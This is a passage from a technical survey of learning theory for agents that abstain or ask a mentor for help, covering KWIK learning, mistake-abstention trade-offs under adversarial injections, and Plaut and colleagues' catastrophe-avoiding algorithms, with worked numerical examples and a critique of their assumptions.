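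The braking learner needs no such test. After 999 labels it can give any number of answers without an error, and it declines about two inputs in 1,000. It relies on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true rule, instead of the 300,000 labels, so the guarantee is only as trustworthy as that assumption. A designer who is 95 per cent sure of the assumption can't claim a 99 per cent chance of a safe run on that basis alone.

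## Abstaining in a sequence of decisions

The braking learner declines only about two inputs in 1,000 because the distances arrive at random. In a sequence of decisions, inputs often don't arrive at random, because how a car drives affects what it meets next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose the inputs.

### Learning without a single mistake

In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, an adversary picks a rule from a known class and then presents inputs one at a time. The learner either answers or abstains by saying "don't know", and it sees the right answer only when it abstains. One wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner's performance is measured by the number of times it abstains.

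If a finite class contains |H| rules and the answers have no noise, a learner using the agreement rule abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because each answer it sees after abstaining eliminates at least one rule. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to prevent it. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner abstains on at most 379 evenings and predicts all the others correctly. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group could take about a million abstentions.

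The bound holds even if the learner's own behaviour determines the inputs. But some classes that are easy to learn when mistakes are allowed become very hard for a KWIK learner. An example is the class of rules that require certain of n yes-or-no conditions to hold. A learner that may err can learn such a rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million abstentions.

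For braking rules with a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1, there is no limit on the number of abstentions. Suppose the adversary presents the distances 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the right answer is always "brake". After ten rounds the learner knows only that the cut-off is above 0.999. The next distance is about 0.9995, and the cut-off could lie on either side of it, so a learner that must never err has to abstain. The same happens in every round. Rounding the cut-offs makes the class finite but may not help much. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, an adversary who moves up one step at a time forces 1,023 abstentions, whereas a learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining rules makes at most ten mistakes.

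KWIK does not specify what happens in the world when the learner abstains. Li and colleagues designed it for agents that explore. In one of their examples, an agent learns the costs of travelling along various roads. If it cannot work out a road's cost from the roads it has already used, it provisionally assumes the cost is zero, which encourages it to take the road and learn the true cost. This is sensible if a bad road only wastes time, but fatal if the road leads into a trap. The learner's perfect record of predictions protects the agent only if the answer comes without the agent having to try the action, for example from a mentor.

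### Fewer abstentions for a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, allow the learner up to k mistakes and show it the right answer after every round. Suppose it has a million rules and may make one mistake. If fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree with the majority, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the right answer eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so it abstains this way at most 1,000 times. If it makes a mistake, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and it can avoid further mistakes by abstaining fewer than 1,000 more times.

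Allowing one mistake thus reduces the limit on abstentions from 999,999 to 2,000. Adjusting the threshold during the sequence reduces it further, to about √(2|H|), or 1,414. If k mistakes are allowed, the simpler method abstains at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) times.

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions with a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
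| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to try every floor in turn, but with two, 14 drops are enough for a 100-floor building, because one egg can break without ending the search.

The kind of mistake the learner makes also matters. Suppose, as before, that each rule marks a single input as dangerous. A learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, because it can call every input safe until it is wrong, but the mistake it then makes is to call the dangerous input safe.

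For other classes, all the mistakes can be of the harmless kind. One algorithm learns rules such as "a meal causes a reaction if it contains any of the patient's allergens". The learner keeps a list of ingredients that might be allergens. If a meal contains no known allergen but two or more ingredients on the list, it predicts a reaction, and if there is exactly one, it abstains. Every mistake is a false alarm, which shows that at least two listed ingredients are safe. Each abstention reveals whether one listed ingredient is an allergen. With 100 ingredients and M mistakes, the learner therefore abstains at most 100 − 2M times.

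The patient can safely skip a meal whenever the learner abstains or predicts a reaction. But then nobody finds out whether the meal would have caused one, and the learner needs that feedback. A laboratory test could provide it without risking a reaction.

### Strange inputs in a random stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies sequences in which clean inputs come at random from a fixed source, but an adversary can inject any number of other inputs. The labels are always correct, and the learner sees each one after answering or abstaining. Wrong answers always count as errors, while abstentions count only on clean inputs. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean, so it cannot calculate its own score, as Heinzler points out.

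The braking learner does as well here as without an adversary, because correct labels on injected inputs can only narrow the gap where it is unsure.

With the drug rules, a learner that follows the agreement rule may abstain on every new dose, so a bolder learner is needed. A bolder learner assumes that any dose between two harmless ones is harmless, until it finds the harmful range. It makes at most one mistake, and the number of clean abstentions grows only like ln T. But the mistake is again the dangerous kind, because the learner finds the harmful range by calling a harmful dose harmless.

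For other classes, the learner needs a measure of how much the remaining rules still disagree. If it knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can calculate the probability that the remaining rules can produce every possible pattern of answers on k fresh clean inputs. For k = 1, this is the probability that the rules disagree about a clean input. The learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension, d, and reduces k by one whenever the probability becomes very small.

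When a new input arrives, the learner checks how each possible label would change this probability. If the probability would keep at least 60 per cent of its value under either label, the learner abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave the probability higher. If that answer is wrong, the probability falls by more than 40 per cent, which can't happen many times. The expected number of mistakes is of order d² ln T, and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 6d.

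If the learner doesn't know the source, the 2023 algorithms cover only classes of VC dimension 1 and rules that require each measurement to lie within certain limits. For these, mistakes and clean abstentions are both of order √(T ln T), which is about 3,700 for a million rounds, compared with about 14 for ln T. Heinzler later corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs.

### What it costs not to know the source

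*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that some of this gap is unavoidable, even for VC dimension 1. Suppose the inputs are nodes of a tree in which every node has 100 children, and the right answer is "yes" for nodes on one hidden path down the tree and "no" for the rest. The adversary divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 children of one node on the path, and exactly one of those children is a "yes". The next block uses the node one level further down the path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects all the others.

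The learner cannot tell which block is clean, so each abstention has a 1 per cent chance of counting against it. If it answers "no" for a new child before the "yes" has appeared, it has at least a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Either way it makes about 0.01 errors per round on average, so its total errors over 10,000 rounds are of order 100, or √T. A learner that knew the clean source would recognize the clean block and could abstain in the others without penalty.

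*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gives the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the source. It runs many learners, each with a different guess about which past inputs were clean, and combines them so that the result is not much worse than the learner with the right guess. The adversary must be oblivious, meaning that it fixes its injections in advance. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and abstains on the order of d²T^(1−α) times on clean inputs, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1/3.

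In November, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced these to T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any α from 0 up to 1. The paper also proved that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than constant factors. The table compares the two results for a million rounds and d = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

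| Clean abstentions | Mistakes, February | Mistakes, November |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 31,600 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 1,000 |

The November algorithm adds up a weight for every set of past inputs whose labels the learner could not have deduced from all its other data. The learner answers only if a mistake would reduce this total by at least a quarter. The algorithm does not estimate the clean source, because an adversary can distort any average over past inputs. For example, injecting many copies of an input the learner has already seen would make the rules look more settled than they are. Extra copies don't reduce the algorithm's total.

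Blanchard and colleagues also improve the result for a known source. For any β above zero, their learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most 2T/β clean inputs. For example, if d = 5 and β = T, then over a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) it makes at most 240 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two clean inputs. This confirms a conjecture from 2023 that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d, not d².

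If a designer can accept the learner abstaining on 10 per cent of clean inputs, β can be 20, and the learner makes at most 52 mistakes however long the task is. This limit is useful if mistakes are serious but survivable. But it can't be reduced to zero. For d = 5, guaranteeing no mistakes would require β below 0.06, and the learner could then abstain every time.

These bounds for a known source also hold against an adaptive adversary, who chooses each injection after watching the learner. If the source is unknown, the theory needs an extra condition on the class, which linear rules satisfy. But the bound on mistakes for linear rules with p features then includes a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million, ignoring constants. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. It is still unknown whether all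 classes of finite VC dimension are learnable when the source is unknown. The algorithms are also far from practical, since they typically take time exponential in d.

### When abstaining hides the answer

Blanchard and colleagues motivate the problem with a processor that guesses which branch a program will take, so that it can start work early. If the processor abstains, it waits until the program has evaluated the condition, which also reveals the correct branch. Waiting is safe, and a wrong guess only wastes some work.

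Yu and Blanchard suggest that abstaining could trigger a human review in driving or medical diagnosis, and a cautious default policy in other applications such as content moderation. A reviewer may provide the correct label, but a default policy usually won't, so both 2026 papers also cover the case where the learner doesn't see the label after abstaining. In this case, Blanchard and colleagues get nearly the same bounds as before against an oblivious adversary.

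This is possible because their learners can learn from mistakes. A learner that answers only where all the remaining rules agree learns nothing from its answers, since every rule already predicted the label. If abstaining also hides the label, the learner never learns anything. A learner that must never make a mistake therefore needs to see the correct label after at least some of its abstentions.

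A chatbot that says "I don't know" usually isn't told the correct answer. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model whose users only approve or disapprove of its answers. With their method, the number of wrong answers over T questions exceeds a chosen share of all answers by at most a constant times √T, even if an adversary chooses the questions. For 10,000 questions, the excess is at most about 100, ignoring the constant.

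The rule that abstaining on injected inputs incurs no loss also assumes that abstaining is harmless. If a car hands over to its driver in a strange snowstorm, the theory assigns no loss, whether or not the driver is ready. If the adversary injected every input, a learner that always abstained would incur no loss at all.

### One action that can lose any amount

*Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, considers an agent that has no mentor and learns nothing by abstaining. This is a bandit problem, so the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. In each round it receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit.

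The agent can easily avoid disaster here by always abstaining, but earning any reward is hard. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A cautious agent may also do badly. Suppose the task has 1,000 rounds and all the inputs are very unfamiliar. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that tries committing once loses 999 in the bad world, while an agent that never tries misses out on 1,000 in the good one. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the added option of going to neither.

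Learning becomes possible if the agent can start with small risks. Liaw and Plaut describe each input by n numbers and measure its unfamiliarity by its distance from the origin, where committing is known to earn a positive reward. They also assume that the expected reward of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at distance r loses at most Lr on average.

1. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). The cubes that come within a distance of ln T of the origin form a trusted region.
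2. Outside the trusted region, it always abstains.
3. Inside it, the agent records the average reward from committing in each cube. It adds an allowance for noise, which shrinks as it commits more often in that cube, and L√n × w, the most that the expected reward can vary within the cube.
4. If the result is below zero, it abstains in that cube from then on. Otherwise it commits.

Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and T is a million. The trusted region extends to a distance of about 13.8, so trying an action once loses at most about 14 on average, out of a possible million. Each cube is an interval of length 0.01. If committing in one interval has earned −2 on average and the allowance for noise is 2.5, the agent commits again, because the true value might still be positive. Once the allowance has fallen to 1.5, the upper estimate of the true value is −0.49 (−2 + 1.5 + 0.01), and the agent stops. The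 agent is therefore cautious only about unfamiliar inputs, and inside the trusted region it repeats an action that has gone badly until it is nearly certain that the action is bad.

The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining outside the trusted region. If the chance of an input beyond distance R is 1/R, about 7 per cent of inputs lie outside the region when T is a million.

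This regret is sublinear for any fixed source of inputs, but the bound is weak. With L + σ² = 1 and constants ignored, the first term alone exceeds T when n = 1 and the task is shorter than about 25 million rounds, which makes the bound uninformative. When n = 2, the bound is uninformative for tasks shorter than about 10²⁰ rounds.

The agent must also know L, σ and T in advance, and the inputs must be independent of each other and of what the agent does. A disastrous action therefore does not affect later inputs, so the model contains no traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in the model is irreparable at every horizon. A loss of 1,000 ruins a task of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a task of a million. The trusted region also grows with T, from a distance of 6.9 for 1,000 rounds to 13.8 for a million, so the agent takes more risks when its task is longer, whereas the learner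 of Plaut, Zhu and Russell takes fewer.

The limit L on how fast rewards change is also hard to justify near a sharp boundary. A millimetre may separate a harmless cut from a fatal one, so L would have to be very large. The trusted region does not shrink when L is large, so with L = 1,000 and a million rounds, a single attempt could lose about 14,000.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

The guarantee also assumes that abstaining is a safe default, earning exactly 0 for every input. Earlier work with a safe fallback action usually assumes that one step can do only limited harm and that the fallback beats the safety standard by a known amount, which lets the agent explore aggressively at a known rate. Liaw and Plaut need neither assumption, but their agent must be able to abstain safely at any moment.

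This is realistic for a bank that can hold a suspicious payment, or for a surgical robot that has not yet made the first cut. Even then, repeated abstention can cause harm that the model leaves out. Holding one payment for a day may be harmless, but holding all of a company's payments for a month could bankrupt it. Once the surgical robot has opened an artery, stopping may kill the patient. The robot then has to choose between two actions that could both be fatal, and it can't find out which is safer by trying them.

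## Turning an ordinary online learner into one that avoids catastrophe

A surgeon acting as mentor can tell a surgical robot which of two cuts is safe before the robot makes either. The robot needs a rule for when to ask that catches the dangerous cases without sending every case to the surgeon. Plaut and colleagues develop such a rule in two papers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* covers only survival. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds reward, for an agent that gets a single run in an environment that may contain traps. Both papers start from an ordinary online learner, which does well when mistakes are harmless, and make it ask before acting in unfamiliar situations.

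### Multiplying the chances of survival

Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a on input x, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The product of the payoffs is then the overall chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the expected value of

ln(product of the mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of the agent's payoffs),

where both products use the inputs that the agent meets.

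With a regret of 0.01, the agent's chance of survival is on average at least 99 per cent of the mentor's, but with a regret of 3 it could be as low as 5 per cent. Sublinear regret is therefore far too weak a goal. A regret of √T, for example, would allow the agent's chance of survival after 10,000 steps to be e^−100 times the mentor's. Regret has to be subconstant for the agent's chance of survival to approach the mentor's.

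The logarithms also make the goal harder to meet trivially. Without them, if the mentor were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in a long task, the difference between the two survival chances would go to zero whatever the agent did. Even with the logarithms, a small regret doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

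### An agent that asks too rarely

Their first theorem is negative. If an agent's number of queries is sublinear, so that it asks on an ever smaller share of its steps, then for a long enough task there is a problem in which the mentor survives with certainty and the agent almost certainly does not. The problem looks easy, since the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are only two actions, and the payoffs never change.

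The construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections and uses a coin toss for each section to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action carries a small risk, which is zero at the edges of the section and rises steadily towards the middle. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in payoffs. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

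Suppose the agent makes at most 10,000 queries in a million steps, and there are 20,000 sections. At least half the sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which gives about 250,000 wrong actions. If the risk changes by 1 per unit of distance, it averages 0.0000125 within a section, so the risks add up to about 3.1 and the agent has about a 4 per cent chance of surviving. With a trillion steps, 100 million queries and 200 million sections, the chance of surviving is below one in 10^135.

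The construction needs more sections than queries but fewer sections than steps, which is always possible when the number of queries is sublinear. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about all of them. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have about a 78 per cent chance of survival even if it were wrong every time. As Plaut and colleagues put it, the agent must either query at a linear rate, meaning on a constant share of the steps, or be nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe.

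The agent fails because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Any pattern of safe actions over the 20,000 sections is possible, so the class of policies has a VC dimension of 20,000, and this dimension grows with longer tasks. A positive result therefore requires limiting the class.

### Local generalization

Limiting the class of mentor policies is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 inside one short hidden range of inputs and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2. If the range is chosen at random from 100,000 equal sections, an agent with 10,000 queries has at most a 10 per cent chance of asking about an input inside it, but about ten of a million random inputs will fall there. An agent that has not found the range will almost certainly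 make a mistake, either inside it or by taking action 1 elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues prove that in longer tasks, too, an agent with sublinear queries becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

They rule this case out by assuming local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in state x. For some constant L and every pair of states x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

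Both payoffs on the left are for state x, one for the mentor's action in x and the other for the action the mentor would take in x′. The mentor may act differently in two neighbouring states, but then using the mentor's action from one state in the other can add only a little risk. In the example with the hidden range, an action's payoff changes from 1 to 0 at the edge of the range, which no finite L allows.

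For example, if a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably also safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a poor way to describe the spot, and a better description would put spots on either side of the jump far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, or L, as long as it can measure the distance from the present state to earlier ones.

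This answer makes the assumption easier to satisfy but shifts the difficulty to measuring distance. Whoever builds the measure must get the 3 mm boundary right before any patient is harmed because of it.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself either. The 20,000-section problem satisfies it, because the risk there changes gradually. Plaut and colleagues need both a simple class and gradual changes in risk.

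### Mistakes that become cheaper

The braking rules show how the two conditions work together. An adversary who chooses the distances can force endless mistakes by closing in on the cut-off, but under local generalization these mistakes matter less and less, because braking and driving on are almost equally safe near the cut-off.

Plaut and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for policies that change action only a limited number of times along a line. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor the first time an input lands in one, and repeats that answer for later inputs in the same interval. After a fixed number of uses, it splits the interval in two and asks again if either half has no answer of its own.

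Suppose the task has a million steps, L is 1, and distances run from 0 to 1. The agent could start with intervals of length 1/31,623 and split each after about 32 uses. It can make mistakes only in an interval that contains the cut-off. In the first such interval it makes at most 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1/31,623, so together they add at most about 0.001. The next interval is half as long, so its mistakes add at most about 0.0005, and so on, for a total of at most about 0.002. So whatever distances the adversary picks, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 0.2 percentage points below the mentor's, and it makes at most about 95,000 queries.

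In ordinary online learning, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for this class against such an adversary. Avoiding catastrophe is easier in this one respect, because the agent has a mentor and the score depends on how dangerous a mistake is. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of every class with finite VC dimension.

### Training the learner on random queries

For more general classes, Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm from an existing full-feedback learner, which sees the right action after every step. They use three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

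An agent that must limit its queries to a mentor can't get that much feedback. In the first reduction, it therefore queries on each step with fixed probability k/T, whatever the state. It passes the answers to the full-feedback learner, which treats the queried steps as the whole task. On all other steps, the agent follows the learner's current advice, and the learner does not update.

If the full-feedback learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the agent is expected to make at most

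(T/k) × R(k)

mistakes in T steps. The reason is that the queried steps are a random sample. The learner chooses its action before it finds out whether the mentor will answer, so it can't do systematically better on the sample than elsewhere.

For example, suppose T is a million and k is T^(3/4), or about 31,600, so the agent asks on about one step in 32. If the class has Littlestone dimension 1, the learner makes at most one mistake on the queried steps, and the agent makes at most 32 mistakes in expectation over the whole task.

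This relies on realizability, here meaning that the mentor's policy is in the class. Without it, typical bounds on the learner's regret are of order √k, which would allow about 5,600 mistakes in the example. Plaut and colleagues note that such bounds are too weak for their final result. However, the mentor's policy need not be the one that earns the most reward.

If the class has a finite VC dimension d but an infinite Littlestone dimension, R(k) is of order d ln k + 1/σ. The number σ measures how spread out the inputs are. No set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. If a car's next position is uniformly random over 1 per cent of a road, and the reference distribution is uniform over the whole road, σ is 0.01 and 1/σ is 100.

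With two actions, the learner can be a weighted vote among a finite set of policies that approximates the policy class. After each random query, the learner multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by about 0.37, relative to the policies that agreed. With more than two actions, the agent can run a separate copy of the learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it, which multiplies the bounds by the number of actions.

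So far the agent is no safer than any other online learner, since one of its 32 mistakes could be fatal.

### Asking when an action has no precedent nearby

The second reduction adds a nearest-neighbour test, which the agent applies before it acts.

1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the states in which this test has already made it ask, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
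3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If it is farther away, or there is no such state, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and adds the state to its records.

Suppose ε is 0.001, and the mentor has braked at a distance of 0.420 and driven on at 0.450. The next obstacle is at 0.4205. If the learner proposes braking, the nearest precedent is 0.0005 away, so the agent brakes. If the learner proposes driving on, the nearest precedent is 0.0295 away, so the agent asks. A test based only on the distance to the nearest recorded state would let the agent drive on, because 0.420 is within ε, even though the mentor braked there.

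In familiar states, the agent still queries the mentor at random, but it uses the answers only to train the learner. It takes its proposed action even if the mentor's answer is different.

Local generalization limits the damage from each mistake. When the agent acts by itself, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so the action adds a risk of at most Lε. The total regret, measured by adding payoffs, is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. In the example with 32 mistakes, ε = 0.001 and L = 1, this bound is 0.032. The regret with logarithms has the same bound divided by the lowest possible payoff, provided no payoff can be zero.

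Plaut and colleagues bound the number of queries by counting three kinds. About 31,600 queries are random. The test triggers at most 32 more, on average, in states where the learner's proposal was wrong. It also triggers queries in states where the proposal was right but had no precedent within ε = 0.001. Any two of these states with the same mentor action must be more than 0.001 apart, so at most about 1,000 per action fit on a line of length 1. With two actions, this adds at most about 2,000 queries, for a total of about 34,000.

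Under the agreement rule, an agent might have to ask about every new dose of a drug that could have a hidden harmful range. The nearest-neighbour test lets the agent stop asking once it has precedents spread across all possible doses. It may then miss a very narrow harmful range, but local generalization implies that doses in such a range can't be very harmful.

However, the test can waste queries. The agent asks in a distant state even if all the remaining policies agree on what to do there. Sekhari and colleagues' margin rule would let the agent act, because the rule depends only on whether the right answer is in doubt.

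### From survival to reward

In the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every problem of their kind also earns nearly as much as its mentor, without any changes to the algorithm. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not ensure this, since an agent can do so and still earn very little, for example by never leaving the garage. The third reduction was already the main result of the first version of the work, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025).

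The environment is now a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. Regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected rewards when each follows its own path from the same start. Plaut and colleagues split this difference into two parts by considering what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent reaches.

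- State-based regret is the reward of the mentor's actions in the mentor's states, minus the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states, minus the reward of the agent's own actions there.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has an action-based regret of zero and a state-based regret of T − 1.

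Let R now stand for the bound on catastrophe regret, in its additive form. If rewards satisfy local generalization, we can treat each reward as a payoff, so the action-based part is at most R. Bounding the state-based part takes more work.

The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. The agent behaves the same way whatever they are, so the bound R must hold for every choice of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. We can therefore choose payoffs unrelated to survival. For each step, we pick any set of states and let the payoff of an action be the probability that the next state falls in that set. The catastrophe regret then measures how much the agent's actions reduce the chance of reaching the chosen sets, compared with what the mentor would have done from the same states.

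Since this holds for any choice of sets, the agent's states can't drift far from the mentor's. At every step, the probability of being in any given set of states differs between the two by at most R. The expected reward of the mentor's actions therefore differs by at most R per step, or TR over the whole task. Adding the action-based part gives

regret ≤ (T + 1) × R.

This argument also needs local generalization for how the environment changes. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states must change by at most L times the distance between the two states. A variant of the theorem drops the condition on rewards and instead bounds the action-based regret by the number of mistakes, which is already small enough.

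### Why the factor T remains

In the example, R is 0.032, so the agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million in reward. The bound includes the factor T because one bad step can still ruin everything that follows. If all 32 mistakes came early and each had a 0.001 chance of leading into a trap, the agent would lose about 32,000 on average.

DAgger's bound has the same factor when the expert can't recover from mistakes, because a single mistake can then add a loss of order T. With 32 errors in a million steps, that bound would be 32 million, which is uninformative because the learner can lose at most a million. With the nearest-neighbour test, recovery is just as hard, but each error adds at most a 0.001 chance of ending up in a worse state, so the factor of a million multiplies 0.032 instead of 32.

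This works only if the learner asks before acting, because a later answer cannot undo an action that has already led into a trap.

The chance of harm per mistake also has to shrink as the task gets longer, or the loss would grow in proportion to T. Plaut and colleagues therefore set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions, or measurements that describe a state. Ignoring constants and other factors, the number of queries and the lost reward are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), while R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives these values for a million steps.

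| Dimensions (n) | Distance threshold (ε) | Queries, and bound on lost reward | Catastrophe regret (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor on more than half its steps and may still lose more than half the reward. The task would have to last 10^44 steps to bring both shares down to 1 per cent, compared with 100 million steps with one dimension.

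The factors left out of the table can make the bounds worse. One term in the query bound contains the largest distance between any two states the agent meets, raised to the power n. If ten measurements each range from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is √10, and its tenth power is 100,000. For classes with a finite VC dimension, the bounds also include the factor d ln T + 1/σ. If σ is 0.01, this factor is more than 100, and the bound on lost reward exceeds a million even with one dimension.

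The high-dimensional rates are poor because the agent has to collect precedents throughout the state space, and the number it needs grows exponentially with n. Traps may not be the main cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko's 2012 regret bound has the same exponent, even though it applies to infinite state spaces in which the agent can recover from every error.

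Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret guarantees on reward for agents that get help in environments with traps, and both assume finitely many states. One is Kosoy's. The other, by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues in 2019, lets the agent ask for help as whole runs from its current state. Its regret bound depends on how harmful an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case grows in proportion to T. The bound of Plaut and colleagues stays sublinear even when an action can be as harmful as possible.

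### What the proof takes for granted

The agent has to measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. If the agent overestimates a distance, the only result is an extra query. But if it judges a strange, dangerous state to be within ε of a safe one, it acts without asking, and the theorem gives no limit on the harm.

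The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The theory assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same state. A surgeon who uses different techniques for identical cases would violate this assumption, even if all of them were safe.

Another limit is the assumption of full observability, which means that the state includes everything relevant. Suppose an artery lies just under the tissue in one patient but not in another, and the robot's camera can't see the difference. The distance between the two cases is zero in the robot's records, so the test would let the robot repeat a cut on the patient with the artery that the surgeon had made on the patient without it.

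The algorithm is also hard to compute, because the finite set of policies in the weighted vote may need as many as (41T)^d members, or about 10^76 for a million steps and a VC dimension of 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though other methods can sometimes avoid listing such a set.

They also expect that recordings of the mentor would help, because the agent could begin with precedents instead of collecting them all by asking. The current version starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns only from queries. It ignores its own rewards, so, unlike Kosoy's agent, it cannot improve on its mentor. It also doesn't learn from near misses. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning.

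When they presented the first paper at a conference in 2025, Plaut and colleagues listed three directions for further work: earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe, doing without a mentor, and applications in reinforcement learning and language models. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* addresses the first direction. Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor and abstains outside a trusted region, but it needs a safe default action and inputs that don't depend on its actions. For experiments, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, with Plaut as a co-author) provides a benchmark for agents that learn to coordinate with experts.

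## Experiments on handing over control after deployment

Plaut and colleagues' agent decides when to ask by measuring exactly how far a new state is from earlier ones. A trained network provides only rougher signs, such as low confidence in its output, and it can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state. Researchers have tested how well these signs work in video games, on simulated robots and with language models that carry out tasks for a user.

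### An expert the novice has never met

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". A learner called the novice first masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert chooses the action, so control can return to the novice after passing to the expert. The designer must set this policy in advance, without access to the expert's answers or the new tasks. The gating rules used while training imitators have the advantage that they can use the expert's answers.

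The results cover 19 environments.

- Three are small grid worlds, such as a room with deadly lava. The test rooms are larger than the training rooms.
- Eleven are video games, with easy levels for training and hard levels for testing.
- Five are tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as packing boxes. The test objects have new shapes and colours.

The experts are programs. In the grid worlds and games, the expert is a policy trained on the test tasks with reinforcement learning. For the robot arm, the expert follows hand-written rules.

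Each step under the expert's control reduces the total reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. For example, if the expert earns a reward of 10 in an episode of 100 steps, its average is 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, handing over 40 steps reduces the reward by 40 × 0.05 = 2. With α = 1, a novice that always hands over control gets a total reward of about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of α.

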